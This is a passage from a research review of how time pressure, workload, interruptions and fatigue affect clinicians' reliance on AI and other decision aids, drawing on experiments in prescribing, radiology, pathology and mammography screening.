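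Swaroop and colleagues' experiments compared the two orders directly. Members of the public chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger experiment, with 316 people, some participants saw a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien and a clock for the 20-minute session, while others saw no timers. The table shows average scores, with half marks for a second-best medicine, and the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people followed.

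| Help from AI | Score, without → with timers | Seconds per alien | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before the person answers | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person answers | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's recommendation came first, people under time pressure followed much more of its poor advice (p = 0.008). Yet their scores fell by only 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for people without AI, so the AI still protected them from many of the mistakes that hurry would otherwise have caused.

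The rise from 41% to 59% probably overstates how much time pressure increased automation bias. Hurried people working without AI advice also chose more second-best and wrong medicines, and some of those choices would have matched the AI's by coincidence. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how many, so they can't be subtracted. The effect also depended on how people received the advice. Among those given a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice, the share of poor advice followed fell from 50% without timers to 44% with them.

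In the smaller experiment, with 159 people, each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who always saw the recommendation first followed 51% of poor advice without timers and 56% with them, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers were not a reliable baseline. The pathology experiment may have the same problem, because its participants also worked with and without a countdown in each round, and half of them started with the countdown. Any lasting effect of the countdown would have made the two conditions look more alike.

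### Clinicians working to a deadline

Mastrianni and colleagues tested AI support for decisions about badly injured children. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems heard 12 simulated cases and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A countdown gave them until 30 seconds after the spoken report to answer. They had no AI for some cases, a display that organised the patient's information for others, and the same display with recommendations for the rest. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI, although a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

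Every case had a countdown, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure changed how much clinicians relied on the recommendations. Each recommendation appeared only at the end of the report, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on to the next case.

Wrong recommendations appeared in time for 71 decisions. In 31 of these, the clinician had already chosen the right answer, and switched to the wrong one in only 2. In another 12, the clinician had not yet answered, and went on to answer wrongly in 6. That is close to the error rate of about 45% without AI, so there is no sign that the wrong advice did much harm, although 12 decisions are too few to be sure. The time pressure was also fairly mild, since clinicians ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions.

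van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, did vary the time. Their 109 participants, mostly final-year medical students, answered 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a search engine for medical papers. They had three, six or nine minutes to search. A three-minute limit is realistic, because the average primary care consultation lasts less than five minutes in 18 countries that hold about half of the world's population.

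When participants felt little time pressure, searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. When they felt a lot, it raised the share only from 31% to 41%, and they changed right answers to wrong ones more often. Although the researchers assigned the time limits at random, they grouped the answers by how much pressure participants reported. People struggling with a question would naturally say they needed more time, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

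This experiment is more relevant to verification than to automation bias, which it did not measure because a search engine returns documents and does not recommend an answer. A prescriber who doubts an alert might look up the evidence similarly, and these results suggest that a hurried search is less likely to catch a mistake. Time pressure could therefore do harm even if clinicians checked alerts just as often.

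Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *The PERFORM Study*, measured how time limits affect doctors working without any aid. Twenty-four trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were different and seem to have been harder, because AI models also scored lower on them (67.5% against 76.9%). Adjusted for difficulty, the trainees' timed score was 56.5%.

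The adjustment multiplies the trainees' score by 1.139, the ratio of the two AI scores. This is valid only if harder questions lower trainees' scores by the same proportion as a language model's. The adjusted drop is still large, at nearly 17 percentage points, which shows why a test of amplification needs a hurried, unaided group. No trainee in this study answered with AI advice, so the study measured general performance, not reliance on AI advice.

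### Countdowns and queues

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines usually come from the number of specimens waiting, whereas their experiment set a limit for each image. A limit on each case stops people from moving time between cases. A radiologist with 80 scans and four hours has an average of three minutes per scan, but can spend one minute on a clear scan and ten on a patient who has had chest surgery. A radiologist who knows where the AI tends to fail can spend more time checking those scans. In the experiment, participants could not use time saved on an easy image for a hard one, and each image blurred after seven and a half seconds, which made a longer check difficult.

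A queue can also be worse than a countdown, because saving time on one case brings the next patient or the end of the shift closer. This gives doctors a reason to hurry even when a case has no deadline. The pathologists gained nothing by finishing early, and each round of ten images at ten seconds each took less than two minutes. The alien experiments were closer to a queue, because participants tried to treat as many patients as they could in a session and could overrun the suggested limit. If the fast habits that persisted after the timers were removed also form in clinics, a rushed morning could affect how carefully a doctor checks the AI on a quiet afternoon. However, none of the participants in those experiments were clinicians, and each block lasted only five minutes.

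Researchers could instead study real lists of different lengths, but a good aid rarely gives wrong advice, so the study would have to be large. Detecting the hypothetical 5-point amplification effect from earlier would take about 2,600 wrong-advice decisions in each condition. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans, researchers would need about 130,000 scans read with AI in a hurry and another 130,000 read with AI at a normal pace. Planting extra errors would shorten the study, but readers might then notice that the AI had become less reliable and check it more.

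## Workload and divided attention

A clinician can have a heavy workload without a time limit. A radiologist may have to read 80 scans instead of 40, answer the phone while reading them, or leave a scan half-read and come back to it later. All of these can raise cognitive load, but the number of cases is a poor measure of it, since 80 routine scans may take less effort than 20 complicated ones. Experiments have tested how competing tasks, interruptions and complexity affect reliance on decision aids. Most research on daily volume uses hospital records, which seldom show how much clinicians relied on an aid.

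### Several tasks at once

The idea that complacency depends on competing tasks goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

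This design separates complacency from ordinary overload better than comparing one task with three would. Everyone in the busy condition had the same three tasks, so the amount of work cannot explain why people with the constant system missed more failures. The single-task result is harder to interpret because people detected failures so well that there was little room for a difference, and some complacency could have gone unnoticed. Lyell and Coiera's later review found automation bias in some single tasks.

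A hospital's AI system usually behaves much the same from hour to hour, like the constant system in the simulator, and most reading sessions last longer than 20 minutes. But a simulator malfunction is fairly obvious to anyone who looks at the right gauge, whereas a radiologist can look straight at a faint tumour and not recognise it. Attention may therefore explain more of the errors in the simulator than in a reading room.

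### Prescribing with wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the effects of task complexity and interruptions. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines contained one that was unsafe for that patient. The system flagged the unsafe medicine for three patients and gave no alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and gave a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check alerts in the built-in drug reference.

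An omission error in this experiment meant prescribing the unsafe medicine, and a commission error meant leaving out a safe one because of a false alarm. Students made omission errors in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 77.8% of those with wrong alerts and only 8.3% of those with correct alerts. They left out the safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and 64.3% of those with a false alarm.

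Simple scenarios had three medicines and complex ones had eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies to check them against. In some simple scenarios, the system interrupted students with a dose calculation that required them to find and remember three pieces of information before continuing.

| Scenario | Omission errors, no alerts → wrong alerts | Commission errors, no alerts → wrong alerts |
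|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% → 79.2% | 3.3% → 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% → 79.3% | 6.0% → 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% → 75.0% | 12.5% → 64.2% |

Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the error rates under wrong alerts. Wrong alerts raised the omission error rate by about 27 percentage points in complex scenarios and 33 in simple ones. Complexity therefore went with a smaller increase, not a larger one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from an increase about 23 points smaller in complex scenarios to one about 10 points larger. The experiment therefore rules out a large amplification of omission errors but not a moderate one.

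False alarms also added fewer commission errors in complex scenarios (52 points) than in simple ones (66 points). Most of that gap arose because, without alerts, students left out the safe medicine more often when the list was long. Some may have forgotten to enter one of the eight medicines.

The interruptions may have been too easy to recover from, because half-finished orders stayed on the screen and students had plenty of time to find their place again. A phone call about a different patient could be more disruptive. The system also interrupted students only while they were viewing drug information, so some were never interrupted. The researchers had to exclude 36 of the 120 students from the interrupted scenario without alerts but only 4 from the one with wrong alerts, which makes the two groups less comparable.

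Lyell and colleagues suspected that their complex scenarios were not hard enough, because students working without alerts missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines in both simple and complex scenarios. They contrast this result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex. The easier version had gauges that marked the danger zones, while the harder one showed only raw numbers, so people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. Remembering those values takes up working memory for the whole task, whereas a prescriber can work through a longer list one medicine at a time. Complexity may therefore matter more when it takes up a clinician's working memory than when it only makes the task longer.

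### Too little effort

In a second analysis of the experiment, published in 2018, Lyell and colleagues tested whether high cognitive load was causing the automation bias. The students did find the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, but those who made omission errors experienced a lower load than those who avoided them. Load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not.

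The students who made omissions had the lower load, which is the opposite of what would be expected if overload had caused them. The result fits better with too little effort, where a student sees no alert, assumes that the medicine is safe and moves on. However, the low load could be a consequence of not checking, since reading a drug reference and comparing it with a patient's history is demanding. The result therefore does not show that giving prescribers more work would make them more careful. A lighter workload might not help either, unless prescribers used the spare time to check.

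The study described earlier of how much students checked came from the same experiment. Students who opened the drug references spent 34% of their time on them when working without alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Some of the drop with correct alerts was probably efficient, because an alert that names the problem leaves less to look up. Wrong alerts gave no such help with the unsafe medicine, but students still spent a smaller share of their time checking than they would have without alerts.

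Complexity also reduced the share of time students spent checking references, from 33.6% in simple scenarios to 19.5% in complex ones. The median simple scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds, and the median complex one took 5 minutes 25 seconds. Students therefore spent very roughly 55 seconds checking references for the three medicines in a simple scenario (18 seconds each) and 63 seconds for the eight in a complex one (8 seconds each).

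Despite this, about as many students opened the reference for the unsafe medicine in complex scenarios as in simple ones. They may have saved time by skipping medicines they had no reason to suspect, which would explain why they checked less per medicine without making more errors. With a longer list or a deadline, they might also have had to skip medicines that needed checking.

Students often made errors even after opening the right reference. With wrong alerts, 46% missed the unsafe medicine despite opening the reference that would have exposed it, compared with 35% without alerts. Similarly, after false alarms, 45.9% left out the safe medicine despite consulting a reference that contradicted the alert. Some people in Manzey and colleagues' simulator also looked at the evidence without using it.

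These results come from students, few of whom had any training in electronic prescribing. They had no time limit, no competing duties and no real patients. An experienced doctor would know more of the medicines by heart and might catch more errors without looking anything up, but might also be quicker to decide there is no need to look. The experiment is good evidence that wrong alerts can mislead new prescribers who have time to check, but much weaker evidence of how they affect a doctor at the end of a ward round with 30 patients.

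### Cases per shift

Radiology has the most evidence on daily volume. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers 643 errors in brain and spine scans at a US academic hospital from 2014 to 2020. Neuroradiologists made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.60 on busier shifts. On shifts with 67 to 90 scans the rate was 3.03, about 2.3 times the lowest. The rate fell to 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more, but those were rare.

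The researchers searched for the cut-offs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also did not adjust for the length of the shift, so some of the busiest shifts may have had more errors because they were longer and the radiologists were tired. But the effect of volume on a given scan could also be larger than reported, because radiologists can get through more scans when the scans are simple, so the busiest shifts may have had easier cases.

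A much larger dataset is less informative. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covers 2.9 million examinations that a company's radiologists read remotely. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This difference is not strong evidence that volume reduces accuracy, because a shift with 100 examinations has five times as many chances to contain an error as a shift with 20.

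The average volume of shifts with an error was 119, about what one would expect if volume had no effect on accuracy. If radiologists had the same error rate per scan on every shift, that average would be roughly the mean volume plus the variance divided by the mean. With the published mean of 67.6 and standard deviation of 60.2, this comes to about 121. Ivanovic and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating errors per scan.

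Volume can also change within a shift. In a study by Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues, as reported in Radiology Business, trainee radiologists had nearly three times the odds of a miss on high-volume shifts, and higher odds during busy moments. The second result is more relevant to how workload affects a particular decision, because a daily total can combine a busy hour with several quiet ones.

In a small experiment, five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and in 16 of 60 when they read twice as fast. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of routine reports that found no such link. CT scans with discrepancies took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, and the others took 25.0. With only 27 CT examinations and wide variation in reporting times, the comparison could easily have missed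 a difference of several minutes.

The findings can both be true. In the experiment, the same radiologists had to work faster than they would have chosen, whereas in routine work radiologists decide how long each scan needs. They usually spend longer on difficult scans, which they are also more likely to get wrong, and this can hide the harm from rushing. Slow readers are not necessarily more careful than fast ones. Muroff and Berlin, whose review of the debate appears in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, also warn against generalising from studies with few radiologists and few scans.

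These studies suggest that heavy volume can raise error rates, but none of them measured reliance on a decision aid. An AI system might catch some of the extra misses on a busy day or add errors of its own, and overall error rates by volume cannot show which happened.

### When clinicians ignore the aid

Clinicians who receive many alerts often stop acting on them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders for recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders,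 and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

The researchers tested two explanations for this "alert fatigue". Clinicians might be overloaded, with too little time or attention to pick out the useful alerts, or they might grow used to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. The results were more consistent with overload. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a 10% lower rate. If clinicians were growing used to alerts, acceptance of newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but six such reminders showed no pattern of decline.

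The 30% drop may mean that clinicians have time to act on only a limited number of reminders. The typical clinician received about three per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, the number accepted falls only slightly, because four reminders at 70% of the old rate result in as many acceptances as 2.8 reminders at the full rate. A clinician who always had time for just one reminder per visit would show a similar drop in acceptance rate without becoming more dismissive of alerts.

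Workload, measured as each clinician's number of visits or patients per year, had no effect on acceptance of alerts. But a full-time doctor has more visits per year than a part-time one without necessarily being more rushed during any of them. The analysis also compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot show whether the same doctor ignores more alerts on a busy afternoon than on a quiet one.

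Timing may explain some of the low acceptance. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study usually appeared at that moment.

Many alerts are irrelevant, so a low acceptance rate is not necessarily a problem. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to review individually and judge which ones deserved a response. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread will eventually dismiss an important one, but this is not automation bias in the usual sense.

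A clinician can ignore an aid's alarms and still rely on it when it raises none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and an AI system flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. It will correctly flag 19 scans and wrongly flag 49, so about 72% of its alarms will be false. Only one of the 932 unflagged scans will show bleeding. With experience, a radiologist would learn to doubt the alarms and trust the system when it flags nothing, which makes commission errors less likely and omission errors more likely. Under a heavy workload, the radiologist could save time by dismissing alarms quickly and looking less closely at unflagged scans.

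*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a system of this kind. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 3.1% said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own first impression. Some 6.2% said they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly after the AI had labelled it negative.

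That last figure could be far too low, because people may not notice that they are looking less carefully, or may not want to admit it. More than a third (35.4%) agreed that the AI made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. They may be right, and using the AI as a safety net is reasonable if they search as carefully as before, but the survey did not measure how they searched.

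False alarms can also add to the workload that makes checking difficult. A third of the radiologists (33.8%) said the extra time spent reviewing false alarms outweighed the system's benefits. In the example above, reviewing the 49 false alarms at two minutes each would take 98 minutes per 1,000 scans. Making the system less sensitive would reduce that burden, but the radiologist would have to find more bleeds without help.

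### Whether AI lightens the load

AI does not always save clinicians time that they could spend checking its output more carefully. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists took longer with AI, and their diagnoses were no more accurate on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them.

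AI predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain, so the average obscured both effects. Compared with an ideal reader, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, even though the two tended to agree for the same reasons. This mistake makes a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees. Agarwal and colleagues reached the same main conclusions in a November 2025 revision.

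The extra time matters more when a radiologist has a long list. If considering the AI's prediction takes an extra 10 seconds per scan, 80 scans take over 13 minutes longer. A radiologist who must still finish on time has to make up those minutes, perhaps by looking at the images for less time or accepting the AI's answer more quickly. Radiologists who use an aid carefully in an experiment could therefore use it less carefully in a department that has counted on it to save time.

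Other studies are more favourable, but their combined evidence is weak. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a systematic review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time found that AI reduced it, but when the reviewers pooled comparable studies, they found no significant time saving. More than half of the 48 had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

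AI may save more time by removing cases from a clinician's list than by adding advice to each one. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each one. If AI had read the examinations first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, it could have cut human reading by about 70%, but it would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. The study used past examinations, so it does not show how radiologists would behave with the shorter list.

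If radiologists never saw the examinations that the AI called negative, they could not make omission errors on them, but nobody could catch the AI's mistakes either. The decision to trust the AI's negative results would move from individual radiologists to the people running the programme, who would make it in advance, whatever the workload that day.

If radiologists read 30% of the examinations and those contained 97.3% of the cancers, cancer would be about 3.2 times as common in the scans they read as in the full set. Finding cancers more often might help them stay alert. But these scans would probably be harder on average, so reading 70% fewer would save less than 70% of the time. Parikh and Lexa warn that reading only highly complex scans all day may be stressful.

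Evidence on the link between AI use and burnout, which includes emotional exhaustion and detachment from work, is inconsistent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 40.9% of regular AI users had burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. In a second Chinese survey, described by Parikh and Lexa, radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. Both surveys collected data at a single point in time, so neither can show that AI changed anyone's burnout. In the second, radiologists with severe burnout might have left before becoming long-term users.

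Liu and colleagues conclude that the association between AI use and burnout was stronger among radiologists with a high workload, but their figures do not rise consistently with workload. Radiologists who regularly used AI had odds of burnout 1.09 times those of other radiologists at low workload, 1.32 times at medium workload and 1.27 times at high workload. For the most frequent use, the corresponding figures were 1.73, 1.24 and 1.60. The survey did not measure reliance on AI, so it cannot show whether exhausted radiologists check the AI less.

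Whether AI relieves the pressure depends partly on what managers do with any time it saves. A radiologist with 80 scans and four hours has three minutes for each. If AI cuts the average to 2.4 minutes, the radiologist can finish 48 minutes early or use that time to check difficult scans. If the department then raises the list to 100 scans, the spare time disappears. Spending three minutes on each scan would now take five hours, so the radiologist could no longer check as thoroughly as before without falling behind.

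Liu and colleagues' survey provides weak evidence of this. Before adjustment, the typical AI user read 131 images a day, compared with 100 for the typical non-user. Hospitals may have given AI users more work, or busy hospitals may have been the first to adopt AI. Comparing the change in the same radiologists' workloads after AI arrived with the change at similar hospitals without it would help to distinguish between these explanations.

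## Fatigue and sleep loss

In the most direct experiment on sleep loss, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an automated aid more carefully and followed its wrong advice less often, but they were students in a simulator. Many people expect tired clinicians to rely more heavily on their tools. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, for example, names the end of a shift as a time when people are least likely to catch a usually reliable system's mistakes. Most studies of tired clinicians measured their work without an aid, or with an aid whose mistakes nobody analysed.

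A radiologist who finishes a night shift at 6 a.m. may be tired for several reasons. They may have been awake for 20 hours (sleep loss) and reading scans for nine (time on task), at an hour when the body clock makes people sleepy (time of day). They have also made hundreds of judgments, which some researchers think causes "decision fatigue", a drift towards easier choices. For a colleague who starts at 6 a.m. after a good night's sleep, only the time of day applies.

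These causes can add to one another. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which sleep deprivation harmed performance about three times as much at night as by day. Time of day is the easiest of the four causes to study, but its effects are also the easiest to misread because patients, staffing and workload change over the day.

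### Awake for more than 20 hours

Manzey's group in Berlin tested the effects of sleep loss in 2011 with 32 engineering students and a simulated life-support system. Each student completed two sessions a week apart, one starting at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the night session first. In each session, they found and repaired faults in five 40-minute blocks. They worked without help in the first and last blocks, and in the other three an automated aid named the cause of each fault. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the software recorded which ones each student had checked.

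The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions and then, near the end of the second, a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, a commission error, compared with 1 of the 16 who saw it at night. The difference is 37.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7 to 61. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but it would have been about 0.22 if one fewer student had made the error by day and one more at night. The result is therefore fragile, although it gives no support to the idea that sleep loss makes people more compliant.

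Students also checked more thoroughly at night, opening 97% of the readings needed for a full check, compared with 92% by day. They spent longer on a diagnosis before ordering a repair (an average of 22.7 seconds, against 19.6 by day), though slower thinking could explain the extra time. By day, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings that would have shown it was wrong, while the nine who rejected it had opened them all. The seven had also been checking less and less as the session went on.

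Taking extra care at night slowed the students' responses to a side task, confirming a communication link, and they rated the work as more effortful. Half of them had a version of the aid that would also carry out the repair if they agreed. When this group had to work without the aid again in the last block, they had much more difficulty at night than by day. Hospital staff might have similar difficulty if their software failed at 5 a.m.

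Without the aid, students correctly diagnosed over 90% of faults, with no clear difference between day and night. Sleep loss therefore seems to have reduced the harm from wrong advice.

### Why tired people might check more

The result fits Hockey's compensatory control model if the students treated correct diagnosis as their main task and let the side task suffer. The Berlin researchers also suggest that checking may have helped sleepy students stay awake by giving them something to do. If so, the effect might depend on having spare time. The students had six faults to diagnose in 40 minutes, whereas a radiologist with a long list may have no time for extra checks.

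Several other features of the experiment favoured careful checking. The researchers told students that the aid was not perfect and warned them to check it. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved after learning that the aid could fail. The students were also only moderately impaired. Their average reaction time was 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day, a difference of about 5%. A doctor on a fourth consecutive night shift may be much more impaired.

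A full check in the simulator also always exposed the mistake, whereas a tired radiologist could check every AI mark and still miss an error. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a laboratory study at Washington State University which suggests that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected, which would include the first mistake by an aid that has always been right.

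Clegg and colleagues used the same simulator to test whether time of day has a similar effect without sleep deprivation. Forty-nine students did the task at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group checked oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to confirm the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had for a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group took a similar number for both.

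The extra checking did not lead to more correct repairs. When the aid was wrong, about 17% of attempted repairs were correct, compared with 89% when it was right, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Training may explain some of the contrast with the Berlin study, because extra checking helps only if people know how to interpret what they find. Clegg and colleagues allowed an hour to learn the simulator, whereas the Berlin students had a four-hour practice session and then had to pass a 45-minute test.

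In a separate multitasking exercise, students noticed 64% of the red warning lights at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m. The difference appeared only when another part of the exercise was hard. Students in earlier research had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant, and a tired clinician who sees checking the AI as a chore might neglect it in the same way.

Both simulator experiments included wrong advice, so they could measure automation bias. Neither involved clinicians, and nobody seems to have repeated the Berlin test with doctors after a night on call.

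### Long days and night shifts

Radiologists seem to make more errors late in very long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 images read by 10 trainees during shifts of more than 10 hours. Major discrepancies between the trainee's preliminary report and the final one occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift.

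The review also reports that longer shifts in Hanna and colleagues' dataset had more major discrepancies, but longer shifts, like busier ones, give more chances for error.

Discrepancy rates in radiology often differ only slightly between day and night. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major discrepancy rates per 10,000 examinations of 13 by day and 14 overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, and 15 by day and 23 overnight for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels. Another analysis of children's radiology found the highest rates between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., not in the small hours.

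Lighter workloads and more rest can hide the effect of night work. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where senior staff corrected slightly fewer reports at night than by day, although the difference was not significant. Junior radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital limited them to 12 consecutive hours and gave them 24 hours of rest before a night shift. These results reflect one rota and do not rule out harm from tiredness where nights are busier or rest is shorter.

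Small audits can't settle the question. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 overnight scans, of which 14.5% had a discrepancy, and reports no significant variation from hour to hour. If the scans were spread evenly over a 12-hour night, each hour would have about 83 scans and 12 discrepancies. The number of discrepancies could easily vary between 6 and 18 by chance, so even a 50% rise in one hour would be hard to detect.

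None of these studies compared radiologists' responses to right and wrong advice, so they show only how fatigue may affect general performance.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found a "vigilance decrement", in which people miss more targets the longer they search. Researchers first noticed it in radar operators during the Second World War. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy for it in the English breast screening programme, where two people read each woman's mammograms.

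Normally, both readers go through a batch in the same order, so they might be least alert for the same women. For about half of the batches, the researchers had the second reader work in the opposite order. If alertness fell during a batch, this should have left at least one reader fairly fresh for each woman, and the pair should have caught more cancers.

The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. But a typical batch had only 35 women and took perhaps 20 to 40 minutes, which may be too short for much fatigue to develop.

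*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, a follow-up analysis by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, joined batches that a reader had gone through without a 20-minute gap between them, to follow performance across 200 women in a row. Readers spent an average of 73.7 seconds on each woman at the start and 55.1 seconds by the 200th. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they recalled fewer women who did not have cancer. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly.

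That last result could still reflect a meaningful drop in cancer detection. For every five additional women whose images were read, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a significant 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast it with their own English study, which estimated a fall of about 4% over 100 women. The two results are much closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. Recall of healthy women also fell in both.

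Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious as they go on, and stop searching sooner. These changes would greatly reduce false alarms and might lead readers to miss a few more cancers, depending on how cautious they were to begin with. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also point out that readers could spend as long as they liked on an image and choose their own breaks, unlike a radar operator watching for a signal that soon disappears.

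The analysis did not measure reliance on a decision aid. If the same shift happened with AI, a reader late in a session might reject more of the AI's false marks but also more of its correct ones, and might look less thoroughly for cancers the AI had not marked. A study of fatigue would therefore need to count both commission and omission errors.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) define decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. Agreeing with a decision aid is often the easiest choice, so decision fatigue could plausibly increase automation bias.

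Much of the evidence for decision fatigue comes from prescribing records. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites two such studies. Linder and colleagues found that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and Philpot and colleagues found that opioid prescriptions for low back pain rose towards the end of the day. The usual explanation is that writing a prescription is quicker and easier than persuading a patient to go without one. However, patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come earlier, and a doctor running behind schedule may prescribe to save time without being mentally tired.

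Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They also published their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the main data, so that they could not look at the data and then choose which pattern would count as fatigue. The main data covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish telephone advice service, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen.

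The main comparison was between nurses on two shifts that overlapped in the afternoon. Nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken about 4. Both groups received calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, so differences between callers could not easily explain a difference between the groups. A second comparison was between calls just before and just after a break.

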